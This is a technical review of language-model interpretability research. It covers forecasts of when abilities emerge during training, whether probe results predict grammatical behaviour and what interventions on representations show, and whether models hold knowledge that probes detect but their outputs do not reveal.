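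In this language, the alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability and ranked the runs almost perfectly by when the ability would appear (a rank correlation of 0.977). A threshold on the training loss ranked them equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe then tested the same rule, unchanged, on new runs. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step interval in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs in a new language.

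To test for false positives, Howe also designed another language in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself, so the head would form whether or not the model could learn to continue repetitions.

| Language | Alarm | False alarms when the ability was blocked | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Previous-token head | 0 of 10 | 975 steps |
| Trap | Previous-token head | 10 of 10 | – |
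| Trap | Previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying | 0 of 10 | 1,900 steps |

The same internal change was thus a reliable sign in one language but useless in the other. The rule that worked in both combined an internal measure with a behavioural one. Even in the simple language, halving the learning rate more than doubled the warning time, so Howe replaced the fixed interval with a proportional rule.

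Internal measures also failed in Howe's experiments on grokking. In one set of runs, some networks formed the right kind of structure but never generalised, and they showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before generalising. No alarm could keep its false-alarm rate below 5%. Another internal measure, which used no labels, initially gave 34,200 steps of warning but raised false alarms when Howe tried it on new runs.

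*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) provides some evidence of prediction in other models. The researchers forecast when induction would appear, using a formula they fixed before measuring the test models. The error was 8.7% with the head that induction depends on and 42.5% with randomly chosen heads, which is no better than guessing. This is compatible with the random timing that Baherwani and colleagues found, because measurements taken during a run can still predict the timing even if the seed makes it impossible to know before the run starts.

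In public checkpoints of Pythia and two generations of OLMo, Howe found that the previous-token head appeared before the ability to continue repetitions. Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters all learned to continue repetitions at about 2.1 billion tokens, or step 1,000. Most of the induction features that Ge and colleagues found in Pythia-6.9B appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. If this larger model learned the skill about as early as the smaller ones, most of these features appeared after the behaviour they support. Whether learning appears inside a model before or after it changes the answers can therefore depend on which internal measure is used.

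These forecasts all concern one well-understood ability. For less familiar abilities, even comparing internal measures with answers can be hard. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, trained a probe to identify the answers that a small reasoning model would later learn to give. The probe was right 5.6% of the time, which beat random guessing (2.5%) but only slightly beat a baseline that used only how common the answers were (4.8%). Lam-Muir also couldn't cleanly track this advantage during training, because a question counts only until the model starts answering it correctly. Each checkpoint therefore has a different set of questions, and the later sets may well be harder.

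Nobody has counted how often an internal change leads to no gain in task scores across the many abilities a language model acquires. Baherwani and colleagues' small Pythia models would be a good place to start, because with some random seeds the models never learned to continue the repeated sequence. If the previous-token heads formed in those runs too, their appearance in the successful runs would be weaker evidence that the model was about to learn the task.

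### Before a rise and after a ceiling

When a score is at the bottom, the model lacks something the task needs, and a later rise can confirm that an internal change helped to supply it. In BERT, part-of-speech F1 had almost stopped rising while the codelength was still falling. The score had little room left to rise, so it could do little to confirm that the compression was useful. None of the experiments that ended a plateau early tested a model whose score had so little room left.

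The explanation for the early plateaus doesn't apply to the probe either. A model that knows the carry is still uncertain about a binary digit because it also needs the input digits. A probe that already labels most words correctly isn't missing a comparable piece of information, and its codelength can fall without any later gain in accuracy.

In grokking, the network continues to change after it reaches perfect accuracy on its training examples. This is not an exception, because its accuracy on new examples is still low at that point and has plenty of room to rise.

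That suggests a test for late compression in BERT. Some scores rose late, including F1 on nouns and names and the results of fine-tuning on grammatical dependencies. A researcher could check whether runs with a larger fall in codelength later gained more on those scores. The published BERT checkpoints cover only five seeds, too few for a convincing answer, so the test would need more runs, as well as a comparison like Howe's, with training text that prevents the later gain. If codelength fell just as much in the comparison runs, the fall would not be a useful sign of what the model was about to learn.

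The test would also have to allow for models losing abilities. Pythia-70M learned to continue repeated sequences early in training, but by 67 billion tokens its induction score, which measures how strongly its best head attends to the right earlier token, had dropped from 0.93 to 0.36. A researcher who saw only that the model's internals were still changing could not have told whether it was gaining an ability or losing one.

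## Does what a probe finds predict what the model does?

A probe's score alone is a poor guide to what a model does, because the model may not use the property the probe finds. Better evidence comes from removing or changing that property inside the model and then checking the output.

### Decodable and used information

Consider these two sentences:

- The prints of every vase aggravate Nina.
- The prints of every vase aggravates Nina.

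Linguists call this a minimal pair, because the sentences differ in one respect and only one is grammatical. The verb has to agree with "prints", not with the nearer noun "vase". A model passes the test if it gives the first sentence the higher probability.

The subject's number (singular or plural) is decodable if a probe can predict it from the model's representations. The model uses it if changing the number inside the model would change its choice of verb. A probe can succeed even if the model chooses the wrong verb form, "aggravates", because later layers may not use the direction the probe relies on. The probe may also be detecting something that is only correlated with the label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of word frequency, which is correlated with part of speech.

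A model's last layer can contain information that the model's answer doesn't reflect. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines cases in which a model picked the wrong value from about 50 candidates. In one task, a linear probe on the last layer identified the right value in 74% of these cases, compared with about 2% for guessing.

Probes can also do poorly on representations that affect the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. Probes recovered little about the count from the objects' representations in the middle layers, but replacing those representations changed the model's answer. In the last layer, probes recovered the count accurately, but replacing the representations had no effect.

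### Parse trees and grammar tests in 32 models

Probes usually find syntactic information in language models. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of 147 probing studies, reports that they find it at similar rates for different kinds of grammatical phenomena. These rates don't show whether a model with a better probe score is also better at grammar.

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether probe results predict behaviour in 32 finished models with up to eight billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and relatives of BERT. The behavioural test was BLiMP, which has 67 suites of 1,000 minimal pairs each, covering 13 grammatical phenomena.

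The probes had to recover each sentence's dependency tree, in which links connect words that depend on each other. The best-known design, the structural probe, learns a matrix B and treats

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

as the number of links between words i and j, where hᵢ and hⱼ are their representations. In the example, "aggravate" should be at distance 1 from "prints" and distance 2 from "vase", although "vase" is right next to it in the sentence. The probe's score is the share of true links it recovers. A second probe predicts the same distances using a rotation and a scaling factor for each dimension, and a third directly picks the word that each word depends on.

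Models that scored 10 points higher on the structural probe were on average about 1.3 points more accurate on BLiMP. This relation was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and the probe score explained only about 5% of the variation between models. The second probe gave almost the same result, and the third showed no relation.

The study shows that these probe scores predict grammar scores poorly, but its 32 models are too few to rule out a moderate relation. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.08 to 0.57.

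Only one of the 13 phenomena, anaphor agreement, was significantly related to any syntax probe. It tests whether a word such as "herself" matches the noun it refers to. But Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe, unrelated to syntax, to predict how similar two words' vectors were in GloVe, an older model with one fixed vector per word. Its score explained about 30% of the variation between models on irregular word forms, about as much as the structural probe explained on anaphor agreement (27%). A single relation between a probe and a phenomenon is therefore weak evidence that syntax is responsible.

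The researchers also compared, for each model and suite, the probe's average score on sentences from pairs the model got right with its average on sentences from pairs the model got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 suites had a significantly higher average for the right pairs in at least five models, and 41 had no such difference in any model. This test is weak on easy suites, however, because a model that gets 98% of the pairs right leaves only 20 wrong ones to compare.

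### Did the probes target the relevant structure?

A score for the whole tree includes many links that don't matter for the test, such as the one between "every" and "vase". So for four difficult suites, Agarwal and colleagues checked only the critical link, which in the example connects "prints" to "aggravate". In three of the four suites, for most models, either the probe or the model succeeded while the other failed on about 40% to 60% of pairs.

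How often a probe and the model disagree depends partly on how difficult each task is. If their results were unrelated and each succeeded half the time, they would disagree on 50% of pairs. If the probe finds the link in 90% of sentences and the model passes on 40% of pairs, they must also disagree on at least 50%, however closely their results are related.

Even the critical link may be the wrong thing to measure, because it connects the verb to "prints" but doesn't include the information that "prints" is plural. Timing is also a problem for the 21 of the 32 models that process text from left to right. These models compute the probability of "aggravate" from their representation of "vase", before they process the verb. The probe uses the verb's own representation, which the models compute only afterwards.

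A probe for the subject's number would match the test more closely, but its results can still differ from the model's behavior, as He and colleagues found for Pythia-6.9B early in training.

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested structural probes on artificial sentences and found that they favour links between nearby words. In simple sentences with adverbs between the subject and the verb, a distance of three words reduced accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Other nouns near the verb also caused errors. Hard agreement tests use this kind of sentence, so when a probe misses a link, the model may still represent it.

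The dependency labels leave out some structure too. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, compared questions such as "What did she think he ate?", "What did she see him eat?" and "What did she expect him to eat?" The last verb and its subject are one link apart in all three. But in each of 13 models, at most layers, the probe placed them closest together in the first question and farthest apart in the third. The models therefore represent differences that a score for recovering the labelled tree doesn't measure.

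### Probing for grammaticality itself

A more direct approach is to probe for the property that the minimal pairs measure. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) did this with 25 models of 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

To build their very simple probe, they averaged the last-layer vectors of grammatical sentences and subtracted the average for ungrammatical ones. They took each sentence's vector from its final punctuation mark. The probe classifies a new sentence as grammatical if its vector, after centring, has a positive inner product with that difference. They fitted the probe to examples from linguistics papers and a textbook and tested it on BLiMP, so it couldn't succeed by learning BLiMP's sentence templates.

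To compare the probe with the model's output probabilities, Li and Kim counted a pair as correct if the probe gave the grammatical sentence the higher score. The probabilities were generally more accurate, but the difference ranged from 13.4 percentage points in their favour to 6.9 points in favour of the probe. The probe did relatively better in larger models, with a correlation of 0.79 between its advantage and the logarithm of the parameter count. On some suites the probe did better in nearly every model, and on others the probabilities did.

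The probe was measuring more than how probable a sentence was. Li and Kim refitted it using improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should then have failed, but the refitted probe's accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. In another experiment, with pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump", probes found no difference at the word just before the verb, where both sentences are still grammatical.

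These results suggest that the poor match in Agarwal and colleagues' study came partly from the choice of probe. Recovering a parse tree and distinguishing grammatical from ungrammatical sentences are different tasks, and a probe for the second came much closer to the models' performance. But Li and Kim compared accuracy over whole suites, so the probe and the model may have gotten different pairs right.

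Li and Kim suggest that some grammatical information in the representations doesn't affect the output probabilities, which would explain why probes do better on some phenomena. Word frequency and plausibility could also explain the gap, because they affect a sentence's probability too. A model can therefore represent a sentence as ungrammatical and still assign it a higher probability than a grammatical one. The probe also has the advantage of being trained on 1,600 labelled sentences, and it scores each sentence using all of its words, whereas the model has to predict each word from only the words before it. Li and Kim didn't alter the models' representations, so their experiments don't show whether the output depends on the direction they found.

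### Removing what the probe found

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test whether a model uses a property by making it forget that property. For part of speech in BERT, the method works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict part of speech from the representations.
2. Remove the direction the probe uses. If that direction is θ, each vector h becomes h − (h·θ / θ·θ)θ.
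3. Train a new probe on the altered vectors and remove its direction too. Repeat until no linear probe does better than always choosing the most common label.
4. Feed the altered vectors to the rest of the model and measure how much worse it predicts words.
5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original vectors, to see how much damage any removal would do.
6. Add the true labels back to the altered vectors and retrain the readout. If its accuracy recovers, the missing labels can account for the damage.

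In an earlier example, "like" had the vector (2, 1) as a verb and (−2, 1) as a preposition, and the probe used the direction (1, 0). After step 2, both vectors are (0, 1), so neither a probe nor the next layer can distinguish the two uses.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT, whose vectors have 768 dimensions. The table shows how often BERT correctly predicted hidden words.

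| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 84% | 240 | 57.0% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 78% | 675 | 57.0% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Named entities | 91% | 95 | 57.7% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 86% | 35 | 57.7% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 52 | 57.7% | 56.2% | 57.3% |

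A probe can find where phrases start and end about as well as it can find parts of speech, but BERT's last layer hardly needs the phrase boundaries to predict words. BERT may have used them earlier, since removing them from some middle layers harmed its predictions slightly more.

BERT's word predictions seem to depend on part of speech, a question that the study of BERT checkpoints left open. The dependence is much stronger for some classes than others. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech labels reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but accuracy on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Nouns were the class on which BERT's probe F1 kept rising late in training, so the late improvement may have made little difference to its word predictions.

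### Collateral damage

Removing 675 of 768 dimensions destroys much more than part of speech. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment with two more precise methods. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average vector of all other classes to the average vector of that class. LEACE also removes one direction per class here, and it provably removes all the information a linear probe could use.

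The table shows the results for the 45-class labels. In this version, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its normal accuracy was 94.1%.

| Method | Directions removed | After removing part of speech | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

With repeated probes, random removal did more damage than removing part of speech, so the experiment could not show that BERT used part-of-speech information. The other two methods also reduced a part-of-speech probe's accuracy almost to guessing, but random removal of the same size did almost no harm. The damage these two methods did is therefore much better evidence that BERT used the information.

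Removing information about the 12-class part-of-speech labels lowered BERT's accuracy by 21 points with repeated probes, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. Most of the drop with repeated probes probably came from losing other information. However, none of these methods is designed to remove information that only a non-linear probe could find, so the smaller drops may underestimate how much BERT relies on part of speech.

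### Removing or flipping grammatical number

Subject–verb agreement suits such experiments because the correct verb form depends on the subject's number. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) removed information about grammatical number from BERT's representations of sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", with the main verb hidden.

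At every one of BERT's 12 layers, a probe could read almost perfectly whether the noun was singular or plural. But removing this information from the noun made BERT worse at choosing the verb only when it was removed at layer 8 or earlier. In the last layers, removing it from the position of the hidden verb had that effect. By then, BERT had passed the information from the noun to the verb, partly through other words, and no longer depended on the copy that the probe could still read.

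Nouns and verbs also had separate directions for number. Removing the noun direction from the verb's position, or the verb direction from the noun's position, had little effect on BERT's answers. These tests used repeated probes, but this result suggests that general damage was not the main cause of the drop.

Another problem with removing a subject's grammatical number is that the resulting vector may be unlike any the model has processed, since every English subject is either singular or plural. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared removing the subject's number with flipping it from singular to plural or the reverse. They used separate probes to score each edit from 0 to 1 for completeness and selectivity. Completeness is how fully the edit changes the target property, and selectivity is how well it preserves another property,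 here the number of a nearby noun that isn't the subject.

In BERT's last layer, the best linear method for flipping number had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72. Removing number with repeated probes had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. BERT chose the right verb 98.6% of the time before the flip and nearly always chose the wrong one afterwards. This is strong evidence that the choice depends on the edited directions. However, the imperfect selectivity means that the edit changed more than the subject's number, and no method was reliable at every layer.

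Newer methods work without a trained probe. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) changes "is" to "are" by pushing the representation in the direction that most increases the score of "are" relative to "is". At the last layer, this direction is the difference between the two words' readout vectors. In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, the method balanced completeness and selectivity better than earlier ones, both on a set of agreement sentences and on CausalGym, which covers a wider range of linguistic tasks. But the edit is designed to change the verb, so a changed verb doesn't show that the model normally uses grammatical number to choose it.

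Results from one model may not carry over to another. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could identify the broader category a concept belongs to in all four models tested. Editing the directions the probes found clearly affected word predictions in two Llama models but often affected them only weakly in Qwen3 14B.

### What does a probe result need to support it?

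A probe result counts as evidence of a model's own competence only if the model also shows the ability in its outputs, on a test of the same distinction and preferably on the same sentences.

The researcher also needs an intervention at the layer and word position where the model makes its choice. Changing the subject from singular to plural in the model's representation should make the model choose a plural verb, while a random edit of the same size should not. The edit should leave other properties unchanged, which the researcher has to measure separately. Changing another internal measure is not enough. Chen and Chin swapped one verb's representation for another's and changed the distances that their probes measured later in the model, but they point out that this doesn't show whether the model's behaviour relies on the structure.

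The usual checks on the probe, such as control tasks, are still necessary because an intervention based on a poor probe may edit the wrong directions.

To support a claim about learning, a researcher has to repeat the intervention at several checkpoints. For example, they could use mean projection to remove part of speech from BERT at step 20,000 and again at step two million. At each checkpoint, they would measure how much probability BERT loses on masked words and subtract the drop caused by removing random directions. If this difference grew as the codelength fell, BERT would be relying more on part of speech. If it stayed the same, the late compression would have made the labels easier for a probe to read without making BERT rely on them more.

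## Do models know facts that they do not state?

Language models sometimes store facts that they state only when the prompt resembles the training text that contained those facts. It is harder to determine whether probes can find facts that no method of reading the model's outputs would reveal. The best-known study, from 2025, found a large gap between what probes and outputs revealed, but later studies that used better methods of reading the outputs mostly found a small gap or none.

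### Stored but not retrievable

A model can memorise a text almost perfectly during pretraining and still be unable to answer questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and wrote six-sentence biographies of them. They pretrained small models from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" They then tested the models on questions about the other half, who had appeared in the pretraining biographies but not in the fine-tuning questions.

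| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, in random orders | 96.6% |

The models trained on one biography per person had memorised the biographies. Given the preceding text, they predicted the first token of an attribute with more than 99% accuracy. A larger model trained on each biography 1,350 times still could not answer the questions.

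To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li recorded the model's representations at several points in a biography and trained a nearly linear probe to predict each attribute from them. With one biography per person, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the birth date, birthplace, university and major that came before it, and a question supplies none of these. With five varied biographies, the probe was almost always right before the text had mentioned any attribute, so the model had tied the employer to the person's name. This explanation also fits the exception that, with one biography per person, the model correctly answered a third of the questions about birth dates, since the birth date always came straight after the name.

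Here an internal measure distinguishes two models that both predict their training text almost perfectly, but it doesn't reveal knowledge missing from their answers. When a model can't answer questions about a person's employer, the probe can't find the employer from the person's name either.

Ordinary web text repeats well-known facts in many forms, which probably helps models retrieve them. In the experiment, including varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people with only one biography. BERT-style models did badly even with varied text, except on attributes made up of a single word or of independent words, such as the day, month and year of a birth date.

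The timing of the questions mattered too. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6% with only one biography per person. They concluded that fine-tuning often comes too late to make a memorised fact retrievable.

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found that fine-tuning can still teach a model to answer questions about facts it has already memorized. They took models already trained on ordinary text and taught them invented facts in a fixed form, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where the meaningless token [X] stood for "mother". They then briefly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on ordinary questions, all with the same wording, about 50 of the 100 facts of each type. Accuracy on new wordings rose from 36% to 76%. In this format the answer always comes right after the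 name and the token, so the model could not learn to depend on other attributes in the way that Allen-Zhu and Li's models did.

Wu and colleagues also kept training models to memorise facts after the memorisation score was perfect. On facts about authors, the model completed every pair correctly after 6 passes through the data. After the same fine-tuning, a model trained for 6 passes answered 89% of newly worded questions correctly and gave the right answer an average probability of 0.41. A model trained for 20 passes answered 98% correctly, with an average probability of 0.69. The extra training had therefore made the facts easier to retrieve, although this became visible only after fine-tuning.

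*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) used prompts alone to separate storage from retrieval in larger, finished models. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as having encoded a fact if it could usually supply the fact after reading the passage that leads up to it. It counted as knowing the fact if it could usually answer each of four questions, two in each direction (for example, where a band played its first concert, and which band played its first concert at that club). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but did not know without it.

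The definitions widen this gap, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. If a model had an independent 93% chance of passing each question, it would "know" only 75% of the facts. But the definitions don't explain why the models did worse on questions in the reverse direction, yet were no worse at recognising the answers from a list of options.

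### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Calderon and colleagues' tests show that one prompt can bring out a fact that another misses. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models also hold facts that show up better in their representations than in any of their outputs. They collect correct answers and plausible wrong answers to a question, give each one a score, and define knowledge as

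K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer)

K is 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, and it averages 0.5 if the scores are random. Any method can supply the scores. An external scorer uses only the probabilities that the model gives to words, while an internal scorer may also use the model's representations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal scorer has a higher average K than every external one, by a margin too large to be due to chance.

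One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table shows how three scorers rated six candidate answers, using Gemma 2 9B.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
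| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs, and K is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. When answers were scored by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" scored higher than three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" higher than none, so K was 3/8. When the researchers instead asked the model whether each answer was true, K was 5/8. "Volvo Buses" tied with "BMW Group", and a tie doesn't count as a correct ranking. The probe gave even the best answer less than a 50% chance of being right, but K depends only on the order of the scores, and the probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, so its K was 1.

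### The 40% gap

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model and used another language model to judge which were correct. If the samples did not include the answer in their database, they added it. For the internal scorer, they trained a linear probe on other questions to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

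The probe had a higher average K than all three external scorers for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, for example a K of 0.70 rather than 0.50. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. The best external scorer in every case was the probability that the model would call an answer true.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. The share was 7.2% under a stricter test that also required the model to give the database answer a probability below 1%.

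These rankings led to only small gains in accuracy. The models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly when they picked the most probable token at each step. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe ranked highest raised it to 23.7%. When the candidates always included the correct answer, the probe's top-ranked answer was correct 32.0% of the time.

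A larger gap in K also didn't mean a larger gain in accuracy. Gemma had the largest gap, but the probe improved its accuracy by only 1.0 percentage point, compared with 3.3 for Llama, which had the smallest gap. K counts every pair that a scorer ranks correctly, but accuracy depends only on the top answer. For example, a scorer that ranks the correct answer second among 50 candidates has a K of 0.98, even though its top answer is wrong.

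Gekhman and colleagues' probe may also have learned to rely on wording. All its examples of correct answers matched the database's wording exactly, while its wrong examples came from unusually random sampling. The correct answers that the researchers added also came from the database, so the probe could have scored them higher partly because of their wording. In the Volvo example, it gave "Volvo Buses", the database's answer, nearly six times the score of "Volvo", which is also correct. Training a second probe on the answers without the questions would show how much of the ranking comes from wording.

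### A model that always says yes

Some apparently hidden knowledge is already in a model's output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each conclusion followed from the premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and the other half were valid conclusions made invalid by a single edit. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

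A linear probe did far better. Given a random valid conclusion and a random invalid one, it scored the valid one higher 96% of the time, even for kinds of argument that were not in its training data. But the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", which can be measured without a probe, was also higher for the valid conclusion in 89% of pairs.

A model can answer "yes" to both valid and invalid conclusions even when it scores "yes" higher for the valid ones, and moving its threshold can recover the right answers. If "yes" leads "no" by 4 when a conclusion is valid and by 2 when it is invalid, raising the threshold from 0 to 3 makes both answers correct. In Qwen3-0.6B, the average lead was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted one new threshold on 29 kinds of argument and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for each kind, and accuracy rose from 50%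 to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect, mainly because it moved the scores back towards the threshold.

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Pairs ranked correctly by the outputs | 88.7% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Pairs ranked correctly by the probe | 96.4% | 98.9% | 98.9% |

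In the larger models, the probe's advantage over the outputs shrank to about one percentage point. The largest model's written answers were less accurate than the middle-sized model's because 113 of the 1,200 contained neither "yes" nor "no".

Villuri and colleagues use the same comparison to diagnose any model whose answers are no better than chance.

| Diagnosis | Ranking by the outputs | Ranking by the probe | What could help |
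|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Good | Good | A new threshold |
| Concealment | Near chance | Good | Access to the representations |
| Absence | Poor | Poor | Neither, because the probe finds nothing to recover |

The logic task mostly shows miscalibration, with some concealment in the smallest model. A second task gave examples closer to concealment and absence. Qwen3-0.6B had to judge where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid, and again it always answered "yes". After four to six moves, the outputs ranked 54% of pairs correctly and the probe 58%. This is close to absence, which here means only that a linear probe finds little. After two or three moves, the figures were 59% and 70%, which is closer to concealment because the probe found information that the outputs largely missed.

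At the end of pretraining, before any instruction training, the smallest model already answered "yes" to nearly everything, while the four-billion-parameter model did not.

The probe's accuracy depended partly on cues other than logic. With the premises removed, a probe still ranked 82% of pairs correctly, probably because many of the edited conclusions were less plausible in themselves. When the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with their roles swapped, removing the premises cut accuracy from 92% to 59%, so most of the signal in those cases depended on the premises.

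A shifted threshold can't explain the 40% gap in *Inside-Out*, because K compares answers to the same question, and raising all their scores by the same amount doesn't change their order. As Villuri and colleagues' work shows, a probe's result still means little until the researcher has compared it with the best available reading of the outputs.

### Which output does the probe have to beat?

On multiple-choice tests, whether a model appears to know a fact depends heavily on how researchers score its outputs. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists all the options, and researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D. In cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the words of each answer. Cloze scoring can penalise a correct answer for being long or unusually worded.

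In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared both with a simple internal scorer in 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between the representations of correct and incorrect answers to 50 labelled questions, then scored new answers along that direction. The direction matched a trained logistic-regression probe.

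On three tests of knowledge (ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU), the direction was 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points less accurate than the best lettered scoring in all 36 combinations of model and test. With 200 labelled questions, it was still 8.2 to 12.8 points less accurate. However, it was more accurate than cloze scoring in 34 of the 36 combinations, so a researcher who compared it only with cloze scoring would have found apparent hidden knowledge in almost all of them.

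The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where the direction beat the outputs in 11 of the 12 models, by as much as 41.3 points. But a direction calculated from the answers alone kept 96% of the accuracy and also worked on separate true and false statements. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that most of the advantage came from a general signal of truth in the answer's text, and that the outputs of larger models come to match this signal. The advantage had disappeared for Qwen2.5-14B.

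None of the external scorers in *Inside-Out* was equivalent to lettered scoring. One, the probability that the model writes an answer, resembles cloze scoring. Another, the probability that the model labels an answer true, is a stronger comparison, but the model evaluates one candidate at a time and can't compare it with the others.

Lettered answers are not always the best way to score a model either. When Villuri and colleagues asked for arbitrary letters instead of "yes" and "no", the four-billion-parameter model's outputs ranked only 3% of pairs correctly in one version of the prompt, which means they had the distinction almost perfectly backwards. Early pretraining checkpoints may not have learned to use letters at all, so researchers studying them would need to try several formats.

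Newer claims of a gap need the same scrutiny. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes identified the kind of outside help a request requires, such as a search or a calculation, in 92.5–94.8% of cases. The models did much worse when prompted to classify the same requests. But the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the models were given four examples in the prompt, so the gap may be partly because the probes had more examples of an unfamiliar labelling scheme.

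### Is the probe reading the model or the question?

A probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly just by detecting that a question is hard. If that is all the probe detects, another model's representations of the question should work about as well. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models of seven to nine billion parameters. They trained probes to predict one model's success from either its own representations of the question or another model's.

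On full test sets, a model's own representations offered little or no advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe could do well by predicting the other model's success. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own representations had no advantage in mathematics but an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, which was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

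The factual result suggests that a model's representations contain some information about its own memory. It doesn't show that the outputs lack this information, because Ashuach and colleagues compared probes with other probes.

The amount of such information also varies between models. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes with classifiers that saw only features of the question, such as its words, length and subject. On two sets of trivia questions, the probe on Llama 3.2 3B was 21 to 25 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers. That margin was 5.7 times the one for Qwen3-1.7B on one set and 2.2 times on the other. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions that it tended to answer confidently and wrongly. Llama's larger margin may therefore come from training after pretraining.

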